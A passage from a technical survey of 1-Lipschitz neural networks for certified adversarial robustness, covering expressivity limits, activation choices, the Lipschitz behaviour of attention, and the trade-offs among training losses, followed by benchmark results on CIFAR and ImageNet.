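The theorem also answers the question that Anil and colleagues left open. If each unit, with value $t$, is paired with a constant zero, MaxMin returns $\max(t, 0)$ and $\min(t, 0)$, and the next layer can give the second number zero weight. Every constrained ReLU network can therefore be written as a constrained MaxMin network with twice as many units.

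### More than two classes

The earlier theorems for Euclidean distance guarantee a 1-Lipschitz network only when there is a single output, which is enough for two classes. Brau and colleagues still described the case of several outputs as unknown in October 2026. Goujon's theorem, a month later, covers any number of outputs. It provides a constrained network whose score vector stays within $\eta$ of $H$, so the margin at $x$ is at least $h(x) - \sqrt2\,\eta$ and the general formula certifies a radius of at least

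$$\frac{h(x)}{\sqrt2} - \eta.$$

That is about 71% of the true distance, compared with 50% for the older workaround of approximating each component of $H$ with its own network.

A better choice of target avoids the loss of half the distance. For each class $k$, let $T_k$ be the signed distance function of class $k$ against all the others. It equals $h(x)$ if $x$ belongs to class $k$, and minus the distance to class $k$ otherwise. At an input of class $y$, the true class scores $h(x)$, the nearest other class scores $-h(x)$ and the rest score no more than that. The margin is therefore $2h(x)$, and dividing it by 2, as the rule for separately 1-Lipschitz scores requires, leaves the full distance $h(x)$.

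Suppose class 1 lies below 1 on the real line, class 2 between 1 and 2, and class 3 above 2. At the input 1.4, $H$ gives the scores $(0, 0.4, 0)$, and the rule certifies a radius of 0.2. With the signed distances $(-0.4, 0.4, -0.6)$ as scores, the same rule certifies 0.4. If each network is within $\eta$ of its signed distance function, the certified radius is at least $h(x) - \eta$. The single-output theorems were therefore already enough for nearly exact certificates with any number of classes, though this requires one network per class.

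### Does the constraint prevent a network from fitting its data?

The best-known objection to Lipschitz constraints is that they make networks less expressive. According to Anil and colleagues, Huster and colleagues proved in 2018 that ReLU networks cannot even approximate $|x|$ if the absolute values in each row of every weight matrix add up to at most 1. This limit on the row sums is the natural constraint for the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

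A short calculation shows why. For any unit $z$ in such a network, let $u = z(1) - z(0)$ and $v = z(-1) - z(0)$. The input itself has $u = 1$ and $v = -1$, so $|u|$, $|v|$ and $|u + v|$ are all at most 1. A weighted sum under the constraint keeps all three within this limit. A ReLU multiplies $u$ and $v$ by factors between 0 and 1, which keeps them there too. The output $F$ must therefore satisfy

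$$F(1) + F(-1) - 2F(0) \le 1,$$

whereas the left side is 2 for $|x|$. The network must be wrong by at least $1/4$ at one of the three points, whatever its size.

The constraint limits the scores a network can produce, but not the labels. Béthune and colleagues note that dividing all scores by a positive constant changes no labels. With ReLUs, one can do this layer by layer because $\max(0, ct) = c\max(0, t)$ for every $c > 0$. A constrained ReLU network can therefore produce any labels that an ordinary one can, in either norm. However, the constraint can reduce the certified radius. For example, if the label depends on whether $|x|$ exceeds 0.5, the score $|x|/2 - 0.25$ gives the correct labels but certifies only half the true distance to the decision boundary.

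Béthune and colleagues also tested whether training can use this freedom. They randomly relabelled every image in CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, so that a network could succeed only by memorising them all. Their network had two orthogonal layers of 1,024 units, a normalised output layer and MaxMin activations. After 250 passes through the data, it labelled 99.96% of the training images correctly. The computed bound on its Lipschitz constant was 1.002.

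The loss function had little effect on this accuracy but a large effect on the certificates. With cross-entropy at temperature 256, the network's certified robust accuracy on the training images was 38.2% at radius 36/255 and 2.1% at twice that radius. With a loss that also rewards large margins, accuracy was 99.8%, and certified robust accuracy was 91% at the smaller radius and 19% at the larger.

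High certified accuracy on random labels is possible because a memorised label can be stable as long as no image with a different label is close by. The certified radius can be up to half the distance to the nearest such image. The experiment is good evidence that the constraint does not stop a network from fitting its training set. Accuracy on new images was 1%, as one would expect from random labels in 100 classes, so the experiment does not show how the constraint affects generalisation.

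### Real limits in the ℓ∞ norm

For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the restrictions are much more serious. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) studies inputs whose $d$ coordinates are all 0 or 1. Any two different inputs of this kind are 1 apart in this norm, so a 1-Lipschitz classifier can certify all of them at radius $1/2$, whatever their labels are. But networks made of constrained linear layers and activation functions that act on each unit separately may be unable to certify a radius larger than $1/(2d)$.

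Logical OR is enough to show this. The label is 0 if all coordinates are 0, and 1 otherwise. Let $e_i$ be the input with a single 1 in place $i$, and consider how much a unit $z$ changes between the zero input and each $e_i$. The claim is that

$$\sum_{i=1}^d |z(e_i) - z(0)| \le 1.$$

This holds for the input coordinates, since each of them changes for only one $e_i$. Weighted sums under the constraint preserve it, and so do 1-Lipschitz activation functions, because they cannot increase differences. The output score therefore changes by at most $1/d$ for at least one $e_i$. Since the score has to change sign between the two inputs, its absolute value is at most $1/(2d)$ at one of them. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, this gives a radius of 0.0006, compared with a possible 0.5.

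The same sum shows that these networks cannot approximate the largest coordinate of an input, even though that function is 1-Lipschitz. The largest coordinate equals 0 at the zero input and 1 at every $e_i$, so the network's error must reach at least $\frac12 - \frac1{2d}$ somewhere. A network that always outputs $1/2$ has a maximum error of $1/2$, so training can reduce the maximum error by at most $\frac1{2d}$. Zhang and colleagues prove corresponding results for the second largest coordinate, the third largest and so on.

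The argument applies to any 1-Lipschitz activation function that acts on each unit separately, including the absolute value, so lost gradient length cannot be the whole explanation. It does not apply to MaxMin, which compares units with each other, but only two at a time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a MaxMin network with at most $\log_2 d$ layers has an error of at least $1/4$ when computing the largest coordinate of its input, however wide the network is. For MNIST, this bound covers networks of up to nine layers, and earlier studies had used at most four. The depth of a MaxMin network must grow in proportion to $d$ for it to represent every possible labelling of the 0/1 inputs.

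An $\ell_\infty$-distance network replaces the weighted sum in each unit with a distance:

$$x \mapsto \|x - w\|_\infty + b.$$

This unit is 1-Lipschitz for every $w$ and $b$, so training doesn't need to constrain them. If $b$ and every entry of $w$ equal $-c$, for a large enough $c$, the unit returns the largest coordinate of $x$. Two layers are enough to represent any labelling of the inputs whose coordinates are all 0 or 1.

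On MNIST at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3, these networks reached 93.2% certified robust accuracy, compared with 2% for a MaxMin network. However, they are harder to train. The distance between $x$ and $w$ depends only on the coordinate where they differ most, so each example gives a gradient to only one entry of $w$. In the networks for CIFAR-10, a hidden unit can have 5,120 weights. A carefully designed training strategy raised certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 from 33.3% to 40.1%, which suggests that training had been limiting these networks' accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that the strategy did not suit datasets with many classes.

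SortNet uses all the coordinates. Each unit adds a bias to them, sorts their absolute values, and returns a weighted sum in which the $i$-th largest has weight $(1-\rho)\rho^{i-1}$, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. Sorting at every unit would be slow, so training drops each coordinate with probability $\rho$ and the unit returns the largest of the remaining values. On average this equals the weighted sum, and whenever the largest coordinate is dropped, another one receives the gradient. On CIFAR-10, SortNet reached 56.7% certified accuracy at radius 2/255, compared with 54.1% for the best distance network. At radius 8/255, SortNet reached 40.4%.

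None of these impossibility results applies to the Euclidean norm. A network can rotate its coordinates without changing Euclidean distances, and Goujon's construction relies on this.

### Corners need many units

In the Euclidean norm, the main difficulty is the network size required. ReLU, MaxMin and the absolute value all produce piecewise linear scores, which can only approximate the rounded surfaces around a corner of the decision boundary. The density theorems guarantee that the approximation can be as close as desired, but they do not establish how many units this requires.

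Leino measured this for a single right-angled corner in the plane. Two hidden MaxMin units are enough to draw the boundary $\max(x_1, x_2) = 0$, and every point in the dataset was at least $\varepsilon$ away from it, but the network with two units could not certify all the points at radius $\varepsilon$. A trained network with 20 hidden units certified more of them, and one with 200 certified nearly all. The smaller trained networks made the corner of the boundary less sharp, so having too few units may reduce accuracy as well as the size of the certificates.

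We cannot infer from one toy problem how much larger an image classifier has to be. Leino also points out that training rewards a network for rounding its scores only near training images. If the boundary has a similar corner near a new image, the network may classify that image correctly and robustly yet fail to certify it, and extra units may not solve this problem.

### Attention has no Lipschitz constant

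All the networks above are built from linear layers, simple activation functions and distances. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, also use attention, which mixes a sequence of vectors called tokens. For tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the output of a basic attention layer at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j=1}^n p_{ij}\,Vx_j, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{(Qx_i)^\top (Kx_j)}{\sqrt d},$$

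where $d$ is the length of a token and $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are weight matrices. The weights $p_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1 for each $i$, so each output is a weighted average of the tokens, up to the matrix $V$. But the weights themselves depend on products of tokens.

These products make the slope unbounded. Take two tokens that are single numbers, $a$ and $t$, and set all the weight matrices to 1. The first output is

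$$\frac{e^{a^2}a + e^{at}t}{e^{a^2} + e^{at}}.$$

At $a = 0$, its slope with respect to $a$ is $\frac12 + \frac{t^2}{4}$, which is 25.5 for $t = 10$ and about 2,500 for $t = 100$. Because the slope has no upper bound, rescaling the output cannot make this layer 1-Lipschitz on the whole space. Limiting the size of the tokens gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but in this example the constant grows with the square of the limit.

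Brau and colleagues describe several ways to bound a transformer's Lipschitz constant. One replaces the dot products in attention with negative squared distances between transformed tokens, but the resulting bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. Another, LipsFormer, uses a scaled cosine similarity and also replaces the usual normalisation layers, which can amplify small differences without limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

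## Which losses bring a constrained network close to the ideal?

Cross-entropy, hinge loss and their variants can all bring a 1-Lipschitz network close to a signed distance function, if their parameters suit the data. The slope limit of 1 keeps scores from growing indefinitely, so the loss determines how training divides a limited margin among the inputs. In simple cases, the signed distance function has the lowest cross-entropy of all 1-Lipschitz scores. But a network trained on labels can at best learn the distance to its own decision boundary, which may be in the wrong place.

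### A limited supply of margin

Take two classes with labels $y = \pm1$ and a single 1-Lipschitz score $s$, so that the margin of an input $x_i$ is $y_i\,s(x_i)$. If $x_i$ has label $+1$ and $x_j$ has label $-1$, their margins add up to

$$s(x_i) - s(x_j) \le \|x_i - x_j\|.$$

Once this sum reaches the distance between the two inputs, training can enlarge one margin only by reducing the other.

The earlier example of one class 1 input at 0.9 and ten class 2 inputs at 1.1 shows how cross-entropy determines this choice. The two margins can add up to at most 0.2. The best score is $x - t$, and setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives the threshold $t$ for each temperature $\tau$.

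| Temperature $\tau$ | Threshold $t$ | Margin of the single input | Margin of each of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.22 | −2.12 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 0.83 | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Below $\tau \approx 14.7$, the threshold that minimizes the loss misclassifies the single input and gives the other ten larger margins. As $\tau$ grows, the threshold approaches the midpoint because the smallest margin dominates the loss.

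Béthune and colleagues prove that cross-entropy always has a minimum over 1-Lipschitz scores on a closed and bounded set of inputs, whereas it may have none without the constraint. If a 1-Lipschitz score is very large in magnitude at any point of the set, it has the same sign everywhere on the set, so it misclassifies all examples of one class with a very large loss. Scores with a low loss therefore share a common bound, and any sequence of them has a subsequence that converges to another 1-Lipschitz function. If the losses in the sequence approach the lowest possible value, this limit attains it.

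At the minimum of the loss, every training example still has a nonzero gradient, and the gradients cancel only on average. Béthune and colleagues therefore expect noisy gradients and oscillations near the end of training.

### What the temperature changes

For an input with margin $u$, cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^{-\tau u})$, and increasing the margin reduces it at the rate

$$\frac{\tau}{1 + e^{\tau u}}.$$

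At a high temperature, this rate is close to $\tau$ for misclassified inputs and almost zero for inputs with a comfortable margin, so training concentrates on errors. At a low temperature, the rate is about $\tau/2$ for every input, so training increases the average margin and hardly distinguishes right from wrong predictions. Béthune and colleagues illustrate this with two classes, each made up of a large cluster with weight 0.9 and a small one with weight 0.1. The best score fits the small clusters at high temperatures but treats them as noise at low temperatures.

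Multiplying $\tau$ by ten has the same effect on the loss as allowing a Lipschitz constant of ten. The right value also depends on the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, all distances are 255 times larger, and $\tau$ must be 255 times smaller to have the same effect. The software default of $\tau = 1$ is therefore arbitrary, and Béthune and colleagues partly blame it for the reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks for poor accuracy.

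Some papers, including one by Lai and colleagues, instead divide the scores by a temperature $T$, so $\tau = 1/T$. A high temperature in these papers has the opposite effect, favouring large certified radii over accuracy.

### The Wasserstein classifier

As $\tau$ approaches zero, cross-entropy becomes

$$\log 2 - \tfrac{\tau}{2}\,y\,s(x) + \text{terms of order } \tau^2,$$

so minimising it amounts to maximising the average of $y\,s(x)$. This average is the mean certified radius, with a minus sign for misclassified inputs. For two equally likely classes, its maximum over 1-Lipschitz scores is half the Wasserstein distance between them, which is the smallest average distance one must move the inputs of one class to turn their distribution into that of the other. Béthune and colleagues call the best score a Wasserstein classifier.

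The best score can be almost useless as a classifier. Suppose twenty inputs of class $+1$ lie at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and twenty of class $-1$ lie at 3, 7, 11 and so on. Moving each input of class $+1$ to the right by 3 turns one class into the other with the least total movement. The best score must therefore fall by 3 between each input of class $+1$ and the input of class $-1$ to its right, and it can rise by at most 1 over the gap that follows. Because it falls overall, it is positive for nearly all inputs of both classes on the left and negative for nearly all on the right.

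At most 22 of the 40 inputs (55%) then get the correct label. Béthune and colleagues report 52.5% because they overlook scores that rise in the short gaps, which classify one more input correctly. With more inputs in the same pattern, the accuracy approaches 50%. The signed distance function classifies all 40 correctly, but its average margin is 0.55, compared with 1.5 for the Wasserstein classifier.

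### The trade-off on CIFAR-10

Béthune and colleagues trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 at six temperatures, without data augmentation. The table shows plain accuracy, certified robust accuracy at three radii, and accuracy under an attack at the smallest radius.

| $\tau$ | Accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Under attack, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
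| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% | 53.5% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% | 48.2% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% | 43.4% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% | 39.5% |

The best temperature falls as the radius grows, from 2 at the smallest radius to 1 at the next and 0.5 at the largest. Lower temperatures also make the certificates tighter. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack shrinks from almost 22 percentage points at $\tau = 8$ to 2.5 at $\tau = 0.25$. The low-temperature scores are thus much closer to a signed distance function for the network's own boundary, but that boundary is less accurate.

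In a second experiment, Béthune and colleagues varied the parameters of three losses, using data augmentation and a network of 400,000 weights. Higher accuracy came with lower certified robust accuracy. At the accurate end of this trade-off, a small network of this kind reached 88.2% validation accuracy without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. They described this as competitive in the 2022 conference version of their paper.

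The position on the curve seems to depend on the loss and not on the training path. On Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small pictures of clothing, one network started at $\tau = 1$ and another at $\tau = 4$, and both finished at $\tau = 2$. Their validation accuracies were 77.5% and 77.2%, and they gave the same label to 93.5% of the validation images. Larger networks were both more accurate and more robust, so the curve is not a fixed limit. Béthune and colleagues recommend comparing two architectures by their whole curves, since a run at a single setting can favour either.

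### Losses that ask for a margin

In a 1-Lipschitz network, the hinge loss $\max(0, m - u)$, where $u$ is the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, has a natural choice of $m$. With $m = \sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, the loss is zero exactly when the prediction is correct and has a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. Increasing $u$ beyond $m$ does not reduce the loss.

The hinge-Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss, or HKR, adds the Wasserstein objective:

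$$-u + \alpha \max(0,\, m - u).$$

Minimizing this loss with $\alpha = 0$ gives the Wasserstein classifier, and as $\alpha$ grows the loss approaches hinge loss. It is the margin-rewarding loss used in the earlier experiment with random labels. Without the Lipschitz constraint it has no minimum, because its first term can decrease without bound.

A smooth alternative is cross-entropy with an offset $\xi$, which training subtracts from the true class's score before computing the loss:

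$$-T\log p_y, \qquad p = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{F(x) - \xi e_y}{T}\right).$$

Softmax turns scores into probabilities. The true class's score must lead by more than the offset $\xi$ before its probability exceeds that of every other class. In their tutorial, Brau and colleagues give $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ as a typical offset and describe losses of this kind as "allocation policies for a fixed margin budget".

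Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss (2025) multiplies this by a factor that shrinks as the prediction becomes more secure:

$$-T(1 - p_y)^\beta \log p_y.$$

This loss was designed in response to certificate regularisation, an earlier method that subtracts $\gamma\max(0, u)$ from ordinary cross-entropy. The subtracted term rewards extra margin at the same rate however large the margin already is, and its slope jumps at $u = 0$.

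The next table compares how much a small increase in the margin reduces each loss, for two classes and four margins. Each row is scaled so that the value for the misclassified input is 1. The settings are illustrative. The target margin of 0.2 corresponds to a radius of 0.14.

| Loss | $u = -0.1$ | $u = 0.1$ | $u = 0.3$ | $u = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy, $\tau = 1$ | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
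| Cross-entropy, $\tau = 20$ | 1 | 0.14 | 0.003 | 0.00 |
| Hinge, $m = 0.2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HKR, $m = 0.2$, $\alpha = 10$ | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Offset cross-entropy, $\xi = 0.2$, $T = 0.1$ | 1 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Logit annealing, same $\xi$ and $T$, $\beta = 2$ | 1 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Certificate regularisation, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1 | 1.86 | 1.76 | 1.63 |

At these settings, certificate regularisation gives correct predictions more weight than wrong ones. Logit annealing behaves like a smooth hinge loss, putting nearly all the weight on inputs that are misclassified or not yet certified at the target radius.

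On CIFAR-100, Lai and colleagues measured a median certified radius of 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii varied more with certificate regularisation (variance 0.100) than with logit annealing (0.080). On ImageNet, logit annealing raised BRONet's certified robust accuracy by 1.2 percentage points at radius 36/255 and by 2.1 at 108/255. The benefit was less consistent on CIFAR-10, where the medium-sized BRONet gained 0.8 points at the smaller radius but lost 2.0 at the larger one.

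Their theoretical argument for the loss is weaker than these measurements. They argue that a 1-Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every training example a large margin. Their inequality states that the average margin loss is at least the error rate minus twice a measure of capacity, minus a sampling term. They bound the capacity by the average length of the inputs, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant and divided by the target margin. A mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has length 28, so with a constant and target margin of 1, the inequality guarantees only that the loss is above about −55, which is already certain because this loss is never negative.

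### More than one rival class

With many classes, a loss can also divide its effort badly between the rivals of a single prediction. Leino and colleagues' method, called GloRo, gives the network an extra "abstain" class with the score

$$F_\bot(x) = \max_{i \ne y}\bigl(F_i(x) + \varepsilon K_{yi}\bigr),$$

where $y$ is the predicted class and $K_{yi}$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of $F_y - F_i$. This is the highest score that any rival could reach, relative to the winner, within distance $\varepsilon$. The prediction has a certificate at radius $\varepsilon$ whenever the winner still scores more than the abstain class. Training applies cross-entropy to all $C + 1$ scores, and so treats a lack of certification as another kind of misclassification.

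Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, noticed that the abstain class involves only one rival class at a time. During the first 100 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the strongest rival changed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of the images, compared with about 10% for CIFAR-10. Lowering one rival's score can therefore leave another rival just as close.

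Their loss, EMMA (efficient margin maximisation), raises every rival separately. For true class $y$ it is

$$-\log\frac{e^{F_y(x)}}{\sum_i e^{F_i(x) + \tilde\varepsilon_i K_{yi}}}, \qquad \tilde\varepsilon_i = \min\!\left(\varepsilon,\; \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{F_y(x) - F_i(x)}{K_{yi}}\right)\right),$$

with $\tilde\varepsilon_y = 0$. Training treats $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ as a constant when it computes gradients. For a rival that already scores more than the true class, $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ is zero and the loss works like ordinary cross-entropy. A rival that scores less, but is not yet far enough behind for a certificate, is raised to exactly the true class's score.

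Suppose the scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.38, the first class is the true one, $\varepsilon = 36/255$ and every $K_{yi}$ is $\sqrt2$. The true class must then lead each other class by 0.2, but it leads them by only 0.1 and 0.12.

- GloRo gives the abstain class a score of $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$, and the loss is 1.36. Its slope is 0.52 for the second class's score and 0.23 for the third's, because the abstain class depends only on the second.
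- EMMA raises the rivals by 0.1 and 0.12, so all three scores equal 0.5 and the loss is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. The slope is $1/3$ for each rival.

GloRo thus pushes the second class down more than twice as hard as the third, though their scores differ by only 0.02. Hu and colleagues found that EMMA gave their LiResNet architecture higher certified robust accuracy than a variant of GloRo that balances accuracy against robustness. The gain was 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on Tiny-ImageNet, which fits their explanation that the problem grows with the number of classes.

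Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, reward the certified radius itself. They start from the pairwise certificate and replace its minimum over rivals with a smooth version,

$$-\frac1t\log\sum_{i\ne y}\exp\!\left(-t\,\frac{F_y(x) - F_i(x)}{K_{yi}}\right).$$

This smooth version is never larger than the true minimum, and the two differ by at most $\log(C-1)/t$. In the example, the pairwise radii are 0.071 and 0.085, and the smooth version with $t = 100$ is 0.069. Their method is for networks without a fixed Lipschitz constant, so the loss also has to reduce the constants $K_{yi}$.

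### When is the distance map the optimum?

In the earlier threshold problem, inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and the class changes at 1. Without a constraint, gradient descent moved away from the signed distance $x - 1$ because steeper scores had a lower loss. Among 1-Lipschitz scores, however, $x - 1$ has the lowest cross-entropy at every temperature.

To prove this, take any 1-Lipschitz score $s(x)$ and its mirror image $-s(2-x)$, which has the same loss because the problem is symmetric. Cross-entropy is convex, so the average of the two has no higher loss. This average is zero at $x = 1$, so its absolute value is at most $|x - 1|$. Replacing it with $x - 1$ gives every input the largest possible margin and cannot increase the loss.

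The last step works for any boundary that classifies all inputs correctly. Among 1-Lipschitz scores with that boundary, the signed distance function has the largest margin at every input. It therefore minimizes any loss that decreases with the margin. The losses differ mainly in where they place the boundary. If the inputs instead extend from 0 to 3, class 2 has twice as many inputs as class 1. Cross-entropy at $\tau = 1$ then moves the threshold from 1 to 0.69 and misclassifies about 10% of the inputs. At $\tau = 10$, the threshold is within 0.00001 of the correct value.

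Losses also differ in whether the signed distance function alone gives the lowest loss. Hinge loss with $m = 0.2$ is just as low for a score that levels off at a distance of 0.2 from the boundary as for the signed distance function. Logit annealing is slightly lower for the full distance, but the difference is so small for secure inputs that it may not affect training. Levelling off does not reduce certified accuracy at the target radius, but it makes certificates far from the boundary smaller than they could be.

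$H$ is not the exact optimum for two scores, because the pair $(s/\sqrt2, -s/\sqrt2)$ described earlier, where $s$ is the signed distance, has larger margins and so a lower cross-entropy. This pair also certifies the full distance, so it is an equally good target.

### Learning the distance directly

If the distances to the class boundary are known, a network can learn them by regression. Béthune and colleagues did this in their snowflake experiment on a 400 by 400 grid, where one class formed a ring with jagged edges and the other filled its centre and surroundings. The final mean error was at most 0.25% of the picture's width, assuming distances were measured in grid steps. This is good evidence that gradient descent can find an approximate distance function under the constraint, at least in two dimensions. However, a small mean error does not guarantee correct labels near the boundary,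 where the distance is close to zero.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues had only the labels of CIFAR-10, so in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (2023) they built part of the ideal into the architecture. In their networks, the difference between any two scores has a gradient of length exactly 1 almost everywhere. This holds if every layer except the last preserves the length of gradients sent backwards through it, and the difference between any two rows of the last weight matrix has length 1. Dividing a matrix with orthonormal rows by $\sqrt2$ meets the second condition, since the squared length of each difference is then $\frac12 + \frac12 = 1$.

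The first condition rules out layers with more outputs than inputs, but image classifiers usually need more channels as they get deeper. The networks therefore rearrange each 2 by 2 block of pixels into four times as many channels, which preserves lengths. The only smooth functions with a gradient of length 1 on the whole space are linear functions plus a constant, so a useful network of this type must have kinks, where the score can stop matching the distance to the boundary.

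They trained the networks with a hinge loss, then compared each certified radius with the size of the smallest perturbation an attack could find that changed the label. A ratio of 1 between the two would mean the certificate is exact.

| Network | Normalised inputs | Raw inputs, valid pixel values only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet9 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| LargeConvNet | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| LipConvNet5 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
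| Unit-gradient networks | 0.96 | 0.70 to 0.71 |

The first three are earlier 1-Lipschitz networks. In the last column, the attack had to keep all pixel values between 0 and 1, so it may have needed larger changes, which would lower the ratio even for an exact signed distance function. The unit-gradient networks certify their margin without dividing by $\sqrt2$, but this explains only part of their advantage, because LipConvNet5's ratio on normalised inputs would still be only about 0.74 without that division.

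The extra condition lowered accuracy. With normalised inputs, the best unit-gradient network reached 72.7%, compared with 79.0% for the best of the others. With raw inputs, the figures were 70.6% and 72.2%. Enlarging the images to 256 by 256 pixels raised the accuracy on raw inputs to 78.5%, because it gave the deeper layers more spatial detail.

A ratio of 0.96 means these scores nearly equal the distance to the network's own boundary. Since the network mislabels more than a quarter of the test images, that boundary is still far from the true one. Regression could correct this only if someone supplied the true distances, as in the snowflake experiment, but a labelled training set does not contain them. The distance from an image to the nearest training image with a different label is only an upper bound on its distance to another class, because the training set may be missing a closer image.

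## How robust are trained 1-Lipschitz networks?

On CIFAR-10, the best 1-Lipschitz network labels 92.7% of test images correctly and has a certified robust accuracy of 81.7% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255. On ImageNet, the figures are 57.0% and 41.2%. A network trained for radius 1 reaches a certified robust accuracy of only 22.4% on ImageNet. On benchmarks with many classes, most of the shortfall in certified robust accuracy comes from images that the networks mislabel without any attack. Attacks can flip roughly half of the correct predictions that lack a certificate.

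### What the radii mean for an image

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. A change of length 36/255, or about 0.14, could move a single colour value by 36 steps, or 1,296 values by one step each, because $\sqrt{1296} = 36$. Those 1,296 values are 42% of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

A change of length 1 can move one colour value from its minimum to its maximum, but turning a black pixel white takes a length of $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$. Spread out, the same change can move $255^2 = 65{,}025$ values by 1/255 each, which is 43% of the 150,528 values in the 224 by 224 pixel images that ImageNet classifiers commonly take. Radius 1 on ImageNet is therefore about as demanding per pixel value as 36/255 on CIFAR-10, and a radius of 36/255 on ImageNet is about seven times weaker.

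### The current scores

The table gives the best results, in percent, for BRONet (2025) and LipNeXt (2026). Tiny-ImageNet consists of 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes. Some of the networks also trained on images generated by diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step.

| Dataset | Network | Weights | Generated images | Accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
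|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | no | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
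| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75M | no | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

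LipNeXt appears to have the best results among 1-Lipschitz networks in nearly every column. Without generated images, two older networks do better on CIFAR-10 at 108/255, AOL with 49.0% and SLL with 47.1%, but their plain accuracy is lower, at 71.6% and 73.3%.

One CIFAR-100 entry looks odd, because the largest LipNeXt loses 8.4 points between radius zero and 36/255 and then 16.0 over the next step of the same size, while BRONet loses 12.5 and 11.4. Hu and colleagues do not comment on this, and the 55.2% may be too high. Brau and colleagues raise the more general concern that, because LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, not only the certification step.

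### Architecture, size and generated images

Until recently, larger 1-Lipschitz networks were hardly better than small ones. Hu and colleagues note that most had no more than 32 million weights and often could not fit even the CIFAR-100 training images well. On Tiny-ImageNet, an SLL network with 1.1 billion weights reached 23.2% at 36/255, while a network of another type with 39 million weights reached 24.7%.

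The LipNeXt results partly separate the effects of architecture, size and data. The next table shows the change in percentage points on CIFAR-10 at each step from BRONet to the largest LipNeXt.

| Step | Accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (68M) to LipNeXt (64M) | −0.1 | +0.6 | +3.4 |
| LipNeXt from 64M to 256M | +3.5 | +2.0 | −2.6 |
| Adding generated images | +3.2 | +6.0 | +11.6 |
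| From 256M to 512M, with generated images | +4.5 | +2.5 | +0.9 |

The generated images affect the certificates most. The two networks in the first step differ in loss and optimiser as well as architecture, so that step doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

When Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt larger without adding data, plain accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy began to fall. They attribute the fall to robust overfitting, in which a network keeps its margins on the training images but not on new ones. Earlier networks underfit their training data, so on these small datasets the limit has shifted from capacity to data.

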